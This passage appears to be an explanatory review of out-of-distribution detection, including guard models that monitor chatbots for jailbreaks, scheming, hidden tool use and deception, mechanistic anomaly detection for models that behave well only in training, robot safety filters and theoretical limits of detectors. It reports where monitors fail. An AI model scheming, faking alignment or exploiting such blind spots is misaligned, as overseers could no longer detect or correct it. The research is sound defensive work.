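Companies often monitor chatbots with a guard model, a second language model trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an OOD score helps a guard model catch kinds of failure that were absent from its training data. Existing guard models have probably been trained on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of conversations.

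The Mahalanobis test used the guard model's final-layer activation at the last token, with safe training conversations as the reference. The team added the OOD score to the guard's score with the largest weight that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The threshold flagged 1% of safe ID conversations. The table gives the percentage of conversations flagged with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

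| Conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
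| Attempts to control the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Mean of the seven failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both tests, because their averages include unsafe conversations of a familiar kind. The improvement is similar with or without those conversations. Adding the tests can also help more than using a larger model. With Qwen2.5 models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both tests caught an average of 29.9% across the seven failures, compared with 28.5% for a 32-billion-parameter guard with neither test.

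Almost all of the improvement came from failures that the guard already detected fairly often. Insecure code and deception about tools were still almost never detected. Perplexity did badly on the tool conversations because only a few tokens were surprising, and averaging over the whole conversation diluted their effect.

The Mahalanobis test detects unusual activations, which need not come from harmful conversations. It flagged nearly all of the Swahili conversations, although they were translations of safe test conversations. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. Twenty examples were probably enough because they added a lot of variance in the directions in which Swahili differs, and the distance divides by that variance. Adding them would also make the test less sensitive to harmful conversations that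 differ in the same directions.

The results depended heavily on which token and model the activations came from. With the guard model's activations, the mean over the seven failures was 38.1% for the last token, 33.4% for the largest value of each entry over all tokens and 31.9% for the average over tokens. With the original Gemma model's activations, all three choices gave between 32.0% and 32.7%, barely better than the guard alone. Feng and colleagues suggest that the last token works best because the guard bases its verdict on it, so training concentrates information about safety there. They compared the choices on the test conversations, which may make the best choice look slightly better than it is.

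### Sparse autoencoders as a residual test

The sparse autoencoder in PLUS rebuilt image features from a few directions in a large collection. The same kind of network can rebuild a language model's activations, and the part it doesn't rebuild is the residual, as in feature reconstruction error. An unusual activation might leave a large residual or need many directions that are rarely active.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combined the two signals in one score, which they also call energy, although it has nothing to do with the logit-based energy score:

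F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation, s is the median squared error on the autoencoder's training data, zᵢ is the strength of direction i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which direction i is active. A direction active on 1% of the examples has a weight of log 99, or about 4.6, and one active on half of them has a weight of zero.

They first tested the score on a small language model they had trained only on simple children's stories without typos. The mean score was 527.9 on clean stories, 568.7 when half the words contained a typo, 558.0 on modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare. With typos in 20% of the words, scores overlapped considerably with those of clean stories. The overlap was greater for Llama 3.1 8B, probably because its training data contained many typos. Its autoencoder was trained on layer 19 activations from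 chat conversations, so the residual measures how far an activation departs from those, not from activations on all of Llama's training data.

Typos in 5% of the words in multiple-choice exam questions also lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and raised the number of active directions. This links unusual activations with errors on average, but it doesn't show that the score can identify which answers are wrong.

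Suresh and colleagues also compared successful and failed jailbreak prompts on Llama. Of the 100 directions most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active for jailbreaks that worked and 5.3 for those that failed. Some gap was inevitable because the team had selected the directions for that correlation. Every prompt sought a harmful answer, so the result concerns whether the model complied, not whether the request was harmful.

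### Mechanistic anomaly detection

All these tests respond to unusual inputs, because an unusual input usually produces unusual activations. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that the model produced by an unusual process, even if the input looks ordinary. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, proposed it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

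The main example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. In the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. A thief could replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras, and the model would still correctly predict pictures of a diamond. Checking the predicted pictures can't reveal the theft, but the reason for the prediction has changed. A detector would proceed in three steps:

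1. Choose a regularity in the model's outputs on trusted data, such as the diamond staying in view.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's internal computation produces that regularity.
3. On a new input with the same output, check whether the explanation still applies, and flag the input if it doesn't.

The Alignment Research Center distinguishes this from ordinary anomaly detection because a model might process an ordinary input abnormally or an outlier normally. The center hopes the method could catch a model that behaves well in training only so that it won't be changed, since its good behaviour and its later misbehaviour would have different explanations. An alarm would let people shut the model down and retrain it, though the center acknowledges that this may be inadequate when stopping the system is itself dangerous.

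The plan lacks a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find one in a large network. The Alignment Research Center thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. In 2026 it still described its work on its website as theoretical research on formal mechanistic explanations. Experiments have therefore used simpler substitutes, mostly outlier tests on activations.

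### Experiments on "quirky" language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions using one of two processes, depending on a name in the prompt. The models learned to answer correctly if the name came from an "Alice-like" group and to use a faulty rule, which is sometimes right, if the name came from a "Bob-like" group.

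The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with twelve other names from each group. Every test prompt therefore differed from the trusted set in difficulty and name, and the detector had to rate the Bob-like prompts as more unusual than the Alice-like ones.

The team compared several kinds of detector. Some computed a Mahalanobis distance on the activations of each layer or a local outlier factor, which checks whether a point has fewer close neighbours than its neighbours do. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how the final answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced. This comes closer to the original proposal because it measures what the activity does. The table gives mean AUROC in percent over the tasks for detectors that saw only trusted data:

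| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 81.6 | 74.1 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 82.7 | 63.9 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 85.0 | 73.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count of newly active features | – | 73.7 |
| Normalising flow, density | – | 58.1 |

Attribution had no consistent advantage. EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, had already reported this in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*. A detector that could also use the unlabelled test data did better, with 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama. But it only works once a collection of anomalies has arrived, so it couldn't catch the first one.

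The averages hide large differences between tasks. This table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| Subtraction | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| Multiplication | 88.6 | 92.1 |
| Modular addition | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| Squaring | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| City populations | 90.9 | 49.4 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 80.4 | 52.4 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 73.6 | 52.9 |
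| Science questions | 52.4 | 41.5 |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8 | 52.8 |

Some of Llama's low figures have causes other than poor detectors. On the test questions about hemispheres, implication and science, Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was no anomaly to find. It had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, where detection was also near chance. Sentiment is the clearer failure of the two, because for populations the correct answer was "true" for every trusted question and for none of the Alice-like test questions, an extreme shift that could have made any detector fail.

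The successes are also hard to interpret. With Mistral, detection worked well on modular addition although the model had barely learned the faulty rule, so the detector may have been responding to the names. Widening the range of names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that the names had helped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC on Mistral of 82.8% on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, and 79.0% on questions where they differ, so it flagged correct answers about as readily as wrong ones. Mechanistic anomaly detection should do this, since it looks for a different process, but a detector that only recognised the names would do the same.

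EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* looked for a reason why detection worked on some tasks and not others. It measured how far apart the two groups' activations were at each layer:

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance of the activations)

This ratio explained well how the Mahalanobis distance performed, and Llama had less separation than Mistral. A user couldn't compute the ratio in advance, because it requires examples of the anomaly. The group concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

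Sparse autoencoders and normalising flows did not outperform the Mahalanobis distance computed on raw activations. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and those of the count of newly active autoencoder features, across tasks and layers. Suresh and colleagues compared scores on individual texts and found a correlation below 0.09 between the Mahalanobis distance and their autoencoder score. The two results are compatible because two detectors can succeed on the same tasks while ranking individual inputs differently.

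### A safety filter for a robot

A robot's controller can act on an alarm immediately. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, a safety filter that uses a world model to predict the result of an action before the robot carries it out. The world model compresses camera images into a vector of activations, the latent state z, and predicts the next state from z and a proposed action. A classifier then checks whether the predicted state is a known kind of failure, such as a toppled block.

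The world model can make wrong predictions in situations its training data didn't cover. In one simulation, a car drove towards a danger zone missing from that data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The predicted state looked normal, so testing that state alone would have missed the problem. The filter therefore tests the whole transition, meaning the current state together with the action.

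To do this, Seo and colleagues train several extra networks to predict the next state. Each one predicts a Gaussian distribution, and the uncertainty score measures how much they disagree:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same distribution, u is zero no matter how wide that distribution is, so randomness that they all predict doesn't raise the score. If two networks predict equally narrow distributions that are far apart, u is log 2, or about 0.69.

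The threshold comes from recorded runs that the world model didn't train on. Steps within a run depend on one another, so the calibration treats each run as a single example. A run's score is, say, the 95th percentile of u over its steps, and the usual conformal rule turns these scores into the threshold ε. With a 5% target, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps in a new run from the same distribution exceed the threshold. Like other conformal guarantees, this one limits false alarms but not missed detections.

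The filter gives each state a safety margin:

margin = min(ℓ(z), κ(ε − u))

The first term is negative for a known failure and the second is negative when the prediction is too uncertain, with κ setting their relative scale. Using the world model, Seo and colleagues train a value function that estimates the lowest margin the robot would encounter from a given state if it acted as safely as possible. They also train a fallback policy that chooses the safest action. Before each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to, so it can detect an unfamiliar situation before the robot enters it. If that state's value is high enough, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy steers the robot towards states that the world model can predict.

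In a simulated driving task whose dangerous region never appeared in the training data, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. A density test on the latent state alone recognised 56%. Raising the threshold by 0.3 lowered the filter's rate to 43%.

Seo and colleagues then tested a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 attempts with each result, and the last column shows how often the filter intervened:

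| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Known failures and uncertainty | 72 | 20 | 8 | 37.7 |
| Same, but counting expected randomness as uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 50.9 |

Testing for uncertainty reduced failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures, but required many more interventions. The version that also counted expected randomness had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the team replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over. The full filter prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures.

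Many of the interventions may have been unnecessary, since the block won't always fall when the prediction is uncertain. A confident prediction can also be wrong, because the networks may all make the same mistake. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that an in-distribution transition doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Their statistical guarantee covers the uncertainty test but not the robot's safety, and they assume the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions.

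## Distribution shifts that feature tests miss

Li and colleagues argue that most of the detectors described so far test for the wrong thing. These detectors flag inputs with unusual activations, but users want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Feature tests measure how far an input's features are from the training features, and logit scores measure the network's uncertainty about its class. An input from a new distribution can have typical features and a confident classification, in which case neither kind of test flags it.

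They argue that detectors make some mistakes that no better score could fix, because classifier training does not require the network to learn what separates ID inputs from all other inputs.

### Features that overlap

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The network classified its own three classes with 95% accuracy, but it didn't need features that distinguish cats from dogs to do so. In a plot of the two largest principal components, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7% on the dogs, barely better than chance. Domain-sensitivity collapse has the same cause, but the network loses information about the kind of image instead of the kind of animal.

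Dogs were deliberately chosen as a hard case for a network trained on cats, and three classes are very few. To measure overlap in more realistic networks, Li and colleagues used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. For each network and each of three OOD sets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist), they trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, then tested it on held-out features. They call this classifier an oracle because it is trained on the OOD data, which isn't available to an ordinary detector. Even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the harder OOD sets from ImageNet. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 100% as error that no feature test can remove.

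### Directions that help with only one kind of OOD data

The Mahalanobis distance did considerably worse than the oracle, so the features contained information that the distance didn't use well. The team traced much of this gap to irrelevant directions, which only add noise to the distance.

They ran a principal component analysis on ID and OOD features together, then recomputed the distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the two transformers. Choosing the number of components by AUROC slightly inflates the gain. But the largest components aren't necessarily the most useful, so a better selection might raise AUROC further.

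With one of the transformers, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD were clearly worse than the full set of components at detecting Textures and iNaturalist.

A detector that uses only some feature directions can miss shifts in the others. Suppose ID features vary independently in 100 directions, each with a standard deviation of 1. One OOD set is shifted by 4 in the first direction, and another is shifted by 4 in the second. The Mahalanobis distance over all 100 directions has an AUROC of about 77% on either set. Using only the first direction raises the AUROC to 99.5% on the first set but lowers it to 50% on the second. Someone who doesn't know which shift will occur can't tell which direction to use.

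The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions, but they identify those directions using only ID data. On ImageNet-OOD, they improved detection over the plain Mahalanobis distance for the ResNets but gave little or no improvement for the transformers.

### Uncertainty about the class

Logit scores also fail when features overlap, because the logits are computed from the features. If images of a dog and a cat have the same features, they also have the same logits. These scores can also fail in other ways because being unsure about the class is different from being unfamiliar with the input.

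A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse fits several ImageNet-1K classes, so an uncertain prediction is reasonable even though the image is ID. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images with more than one correct label. Networks' predictions were much less certain for these images than for other ID images, and logit scores separated the multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

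Networks can also fail in the opposite way, by answering confidently on an OOD input. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. On a ResNet-50 and other ImageNet networks, logit scores were close to chance at detecting the "striped" images in Textures as OOD. However, many of those images show zebras, an ID class, which weakens this evidence.

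The team also tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID sentence pairs, four logit scores accepted 95% to 96% of pairs from SNLI, about as many as random scores would. SNLI uses the same task with sentences from image captions, so this is a covariate shift, and most benchmarks would count accepting these pairs as correct. The scores also accepted 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which is more troubling because QNLI uses a different task.

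### Remedies that leave the problem in place

Li and colleagues tested most of the usual ways to improve a detector. Adding a standardised Mahalanobis distance to MSP helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD, and ViM was similarly inconsistent. No combination can help where in-distribution and OOD inputs have overlapping features, because both scores in the sum are computed from the same features.

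To test outlier exposure, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a large collection of small photographs as outliers, and averaged three runs of each. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes, but it lowered accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10%, measured on similar photographs from other sources and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The outliers and many of the photographs from other sources came from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to assign low confidence to anything that looks like an ImageNet picture. That wouldn't explain the drop in accuracy on corrupted images. The experiment used one network design and one outlier collection, so other choices might reduce accuracy less.

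A classifier with an extra "none of these" class can still miss OOD inputs that resemble its ID classes, although the extra class seems to address the complaint directly by making the network learn what separates ID inputs from others. The team trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. Using only two outlier classes made this a very demanding test, since Hendrycks and colleagues had found that detection improved with more outlier classes, up to a point.

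Another approach uses uncertainty about the network's weights, which one can estimate from the disagreement between several networks, as UNISafe does for robots. This uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate and would nearly vanish with unlimited ID data, even though OOD inputs would still exist. In an experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues replaced the final layer of a ResNet-18 with a version that tracks uncertainty about its weights. More training data made it worse at detection, until it did about as badly as an ordinary final layer. However, some uncertainty would remain along any direction in which training features never vary, because more data can't determine the weights there. Detection based on this remaining uncertainty fails when features do vary a little in every direction, or when OOD features overlap with ID features.

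### Larger networks and more training data

Scale helps more than the other remedies, because a network that has learned to recognise more things has more features with which to tell inputs apart. The table shows FPR95 in percent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large DINOv2 network:

| OOD images and score | ResNet-50 | ViT-G/14 DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD, MSP | 77.4 | 56.2 |
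| ImageNet-OOD, largest logit | 80.4 | 44.8 |
| Textures, MSP | 66.2 | 48.0 |
| Textures, largest logit | 54.4 | 34.4 |

The networks differ in design and training method as well as in size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The remaining errors are large. On ImageNet-OOD, the linear oracle for ViT-G/14 had an error of over 5%, which Li and colleagues attribute to overlapping features. The best of six existing detectors did clearly worse than the oracle, and using OOD data to choose the most useful components closed much of the gap.

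Some apparent gains from scale come from pre-training on the test images. Among 54 networks, the AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, then varied widely. It jumped for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from that collection, so they weren't OOD relative to those networks' full training history.

### Density models that fit better and detect worse

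A density model describes the ID data as a whole instead of only the differences between classes, but Li and colleagues found that a better fit didn't reliably give better detection. They fitted the Gaussian mixture used for the Mahalanobis distance to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. The fit to the ID features worsened, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

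This isn't a general argument for using the identity matrix, which is equivalent to using Euclidean distance, because Euclidean distance did worse than the Mahalanobis distance on Kamoi and Kobayashi's house numbers.

Models of whole images gave mixed results too. The team trained normalising flows of several sizes on photographs of faces and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Detection improved at first as the flows fitted the faces better, then got worse. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly on Textures when the team used its training loss as the OOD score. The model could often restore noisy images from Textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

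Part of the difficulty is deciding which differences count. Suppose half of the training images show dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, spread evenly over 10 breeds. A model that learns the frequency of every breed gives each dog breed a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%. It therefore rates every dog as 100 times as unusual as every cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect cars. A model that learns only the frequency of each species would do better, but choosing it requires knowing what the detector is for.

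### How far the criticism reaches

The oracle's error suggests that ID and OOD features overlap, but another detector could still have a lower error. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can separate two groups only if a flat boundary runs between them. In the earlier example of ID features on a circle and an OOD feature at its centre, no straight line separates them well, but a nearest-neighbour test does. The oracle also used only the layer before the output. Earlier layers may keep information that later ones discard, and PRISM's gains on medical images came partly from using those earlier layers.

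A detector can be useful even if it measures something other than the distribution. A smoke alarm detects particles in the air, not fire, and it works because the two usually occur together. Unusual features can similarly indicate OOD inputs, and detectors catch most OOD inputs on many far-OOD benchmarks. The dog experiment shows that this connection can fail completely, but not how often it will fail in a given application.

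A user may also care more about whether the network will handle an input correctly than about where the input came from. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a density model to a classifier's features and found that the classifier tended to make errors on inputs whose features had low probability under that model. They used this to detect ordinary mistakes on test images as well as OOD inputs. Such a detector could be useful even if it accepted many harmless shifts. For instance, Ren, Luo and colleagues' translation scores did not flag legal texts that the network translated well.

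This defence works for covariate shift but not for new classes. A network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks will mislabel every dog, so each dog the detector accepts is an error the user would want to catch. Li and colleagues similarly recommend deciding first whether a system should handle a shift or flag it.

### The best test depends on the OOD data

Some of these limits follow from short mathematical arguments. If ID and OOD features have the same distribution, a random ID feature and a random OOD feature are equally likely to have the higher score. Any score computed from these features, however complicated, therefore has an AUROC of 50%.

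Partial overlap also sets a limit. Let δ be the largest difference that any test can achieve between the share of OOD inputs it flags and the share of ID inputs it flags. Then

AUROC ≤ ½ + δ − δ²/2

No score based on these features can exceed 59.5% when δ = 0.1, or 87.5% when δ = 0.5. This limit holds for every detector that uses the same features, unlike the linear oracle's error. But δ is very hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions.

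When p and q differ, the best OOD score is their ratio:

S(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Let p be the density of ID inputs and q the density of OOD inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio q/p catches the most OOD inputs at any chosen false alarm rate, and therefore gives the highest possible AUROC. We can estimate p from ID data, but those data contain no information about q.

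Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while OOD values have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The ratio is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best test simply flags large values. A perfect model of the ID density instead flags values far from 0 in either direction. The table adds the case where the OOD mean is −2, and gives AUROC in percent:

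| Score | OOD mean 2 | OOD mean −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from 0 (perfect ID density) | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| x (flags large values) | 92.1 | 7.9 |
| −x (flags small values) | 7.9 | 92.1 |

Li and colleagues use the first case to show that a badly fitting density model can be a better detector. If the model's mean moves far to the left, it flags only large values and its AUROC approaches 92.1%. The second case shows that the badly fitting model is better only if we know which side the OOD values will fall on, while the accurate model works reasonably well on both sides.

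The relative Mahalanobis distance and outlier exposure both rely on a guess of this kind about q.

### Every fixed score has a blind spot

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that, under a mild technical condition, any fixed test is no better than chance against some OOD distribution, even if the test uses the exact ID density. The test reduces each input to a single score, so many different inputs share the same score. An OOD distribution can therefore produce every score as often as the ID distribution does, but concentrate on only some of the inputs with that score.

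One example uses two-dimensional ID data from a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. The OOD distribution moves each ID point to the diagonal line through the origin, keeping its distance from the origin. The ID density depends only on that distance, so the density score has an AUROC of 50%. The Mahalanobis distance and the typicality test fail for the same reason. The OOD data are still easy to recognise, since they all lie on a line that ID points practically never fall on. A test that flagged points on the diagonal would detect them perfectly, but it would miss other kinds of OOD data.

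The theorem proves only that such a distribution exists, not that a deployed detector will encounter it. In practice, comparing detectors requires stating which OOD distributions matter. An attacker who knows the detector can also construct inputs that defeat it.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that error is unavoidable when the ID and OOD distributions overlap, because some inputs could have come from either. In that case, an imperfect density model can detect OOD inputs better than a perfect one. They demonstrated this using images generated by a trained normalising flow as ID data, because the exact density of these images was known. They trained a second flow on 40,000 of the images. With photographs of faces as OOD data, the true density had an AUROC of 96%, while the second flow, which fitted the ID images less well, had 98%.

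They are more optimistic about density than Li and colleagues when the distributions don't overlap. A perfect model would then give every OOD input a density of zero and detect all of them, so they blame estimation error for failures such as the high likelihood models give to images of house numbers. Very small errors can cause such failures. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 OOD images, and a model wrongly moves just over 1% of its probability to the OOD images, spread evenly. Each OOD image then gets a higher probability than any ID image. The average log-likelihood of the ID images, the usual measure of fit, falls by only about 0.01, so the model would still look excellent.

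These two accounts are compatible. Photographs of cats and dogs hardly overlap, so a perfect density model of cat photographs could detect dogs. But a network can map a cat and a dog to the same feature vector, and then even a perfect density model of the features could not tell them apart.

### When ID data are enough to learn a detector

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm trained only on ID examples can learn to detect OOD inputs. They started with a set of detectors the algorithm can choose from and a set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the expected error of the chosen detector approaches the lowest error any detector in the set can achieve. This must hold for every pair, at a rate that doesn't depend on the pair.

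If every pair of distributions is possible, detection isn't learnable for any set of detectors in which some accept an input that others flag. One reason is that the ID and OOD distributions can overlap. Suppose ID values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and OOD values between 0.5 and 1.5. A detector must either accept or flag the values between 0.5 and 1. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting them gives an error of 5% and flagging them gives 45%. If 90% are OOD, the figures are reversed. ID examples contain no information about the proportion of inputs that are OOD, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both cases.

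Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap and the set of detectors has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the detectors can split into accepted and flagged in every possible way. In ordinary classification, where training includes examples of every class, a finite VC dimension is enough to make learning possible.

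For fully connected neural networks, they found that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but this helps little in practice because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7,398 different images.

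Their positive results rely on stronger conditions. When the number of possible ID distributions is limited and the inputs lie in a bounded region, detection is learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single detector comes close to the lowest achievable error on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Checking this condition requires knowing which OOD distributions are possible.

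These theorems concern error rates, which depend on the base rate of OOD inputs. AUROC doesn't, so Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and found similar limits. Removing the base rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ID inputs are A or B with equal probability, and OOD inputs are either always A or always B. Giving A the higher OOD score produces an AUROC of 75% in the first case and 25% in the second. The ID examples are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can use them to choose the right ranking. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

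### Assumptions that restore learnability

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability in two ways. They assume that the base rate is known, which can make detection learnable even with some overlap. They also distinguish uniform learnability, where the number of ID examples needed can be fixed in advance, from non-uniform learnability, where that number may depend on the ID distribution.

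They first strengthened the negative result by showing that if the only assumption is that ID and OOD inputs never coincide, detection isn't learnable even in the weaker, non-uniform sense. This holds even without restrictions on the detectors. Suppose the ID inputs are a million numbers scattered between 0 and 1, and the OOD inputs are other numbers in between. An algorithm trained on 1,000 of the ID numbers can't distinguish an unseen ID number from an OOD one. If a share π of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) for every such pair of distributions. With π = 10%, this is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error from accepting everything. The proof also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, using a set of detectors with a VC dimension of only 1.

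Further assumptions make detection learnable:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known minimum gap between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | If ID inputs lie in a region of known maximum size |
| ID or OOD density is smooth, to a known degree | Yes | If ID inputs lie in a region of known maximum size |
| ID region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
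| ID region is convex and ID data have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If the gap τ is known, the algorithm accepts every input within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarm rate falls as training examples fill the ID region. This is a nearest-neighbour test with k = 1 and a threshold fixed in advance. Fang and colleagues had shown that k-NN detection approaches the lowest possible error when there is a gap and the inputs lie in a bounded region.

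Smooth densities allow some near-OOD detection, because a smooth density can't jump from zero to a high value. If the OOD density is smooth and is zero throughout the ID region, it must stay low just outside that region, so few OOD inputs lie very close to ID ones. The algorithm can then accept a small neighbourhood around each training example at little risk. If the ID density is smooth instead, the algorithm estimates that density and accepts the regions where it is high enough.

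A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the ID region is convex, the algorithm can accept every point in the smallest convex region that contains all the training examples. This fails when most ID inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle, because the accepted region is a polygon that touches the edge only at the training examples. Requiring the ID data to have a density rules this out, since the edge then has zero probability.

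These theorems explain how detection from ID data alone can succeed, but their conditions are hard to meet with high-dimensional features. The nearest-neighbour algorithm needs enough examples to cover most of the ID region. If that region were a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, covering it would take more than 95 trillion balls of radius 0.1. Real features often vary in fewer directions, which reduces the number needed.

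The gap also has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that a suitably trained network may create such a gap in its features, and suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data have helpful properties of this kind. Training can also remove a gap. The network that learned airplanes, cats and trucks produced similar features for dogs and cats, even though the photographs were plainly different.
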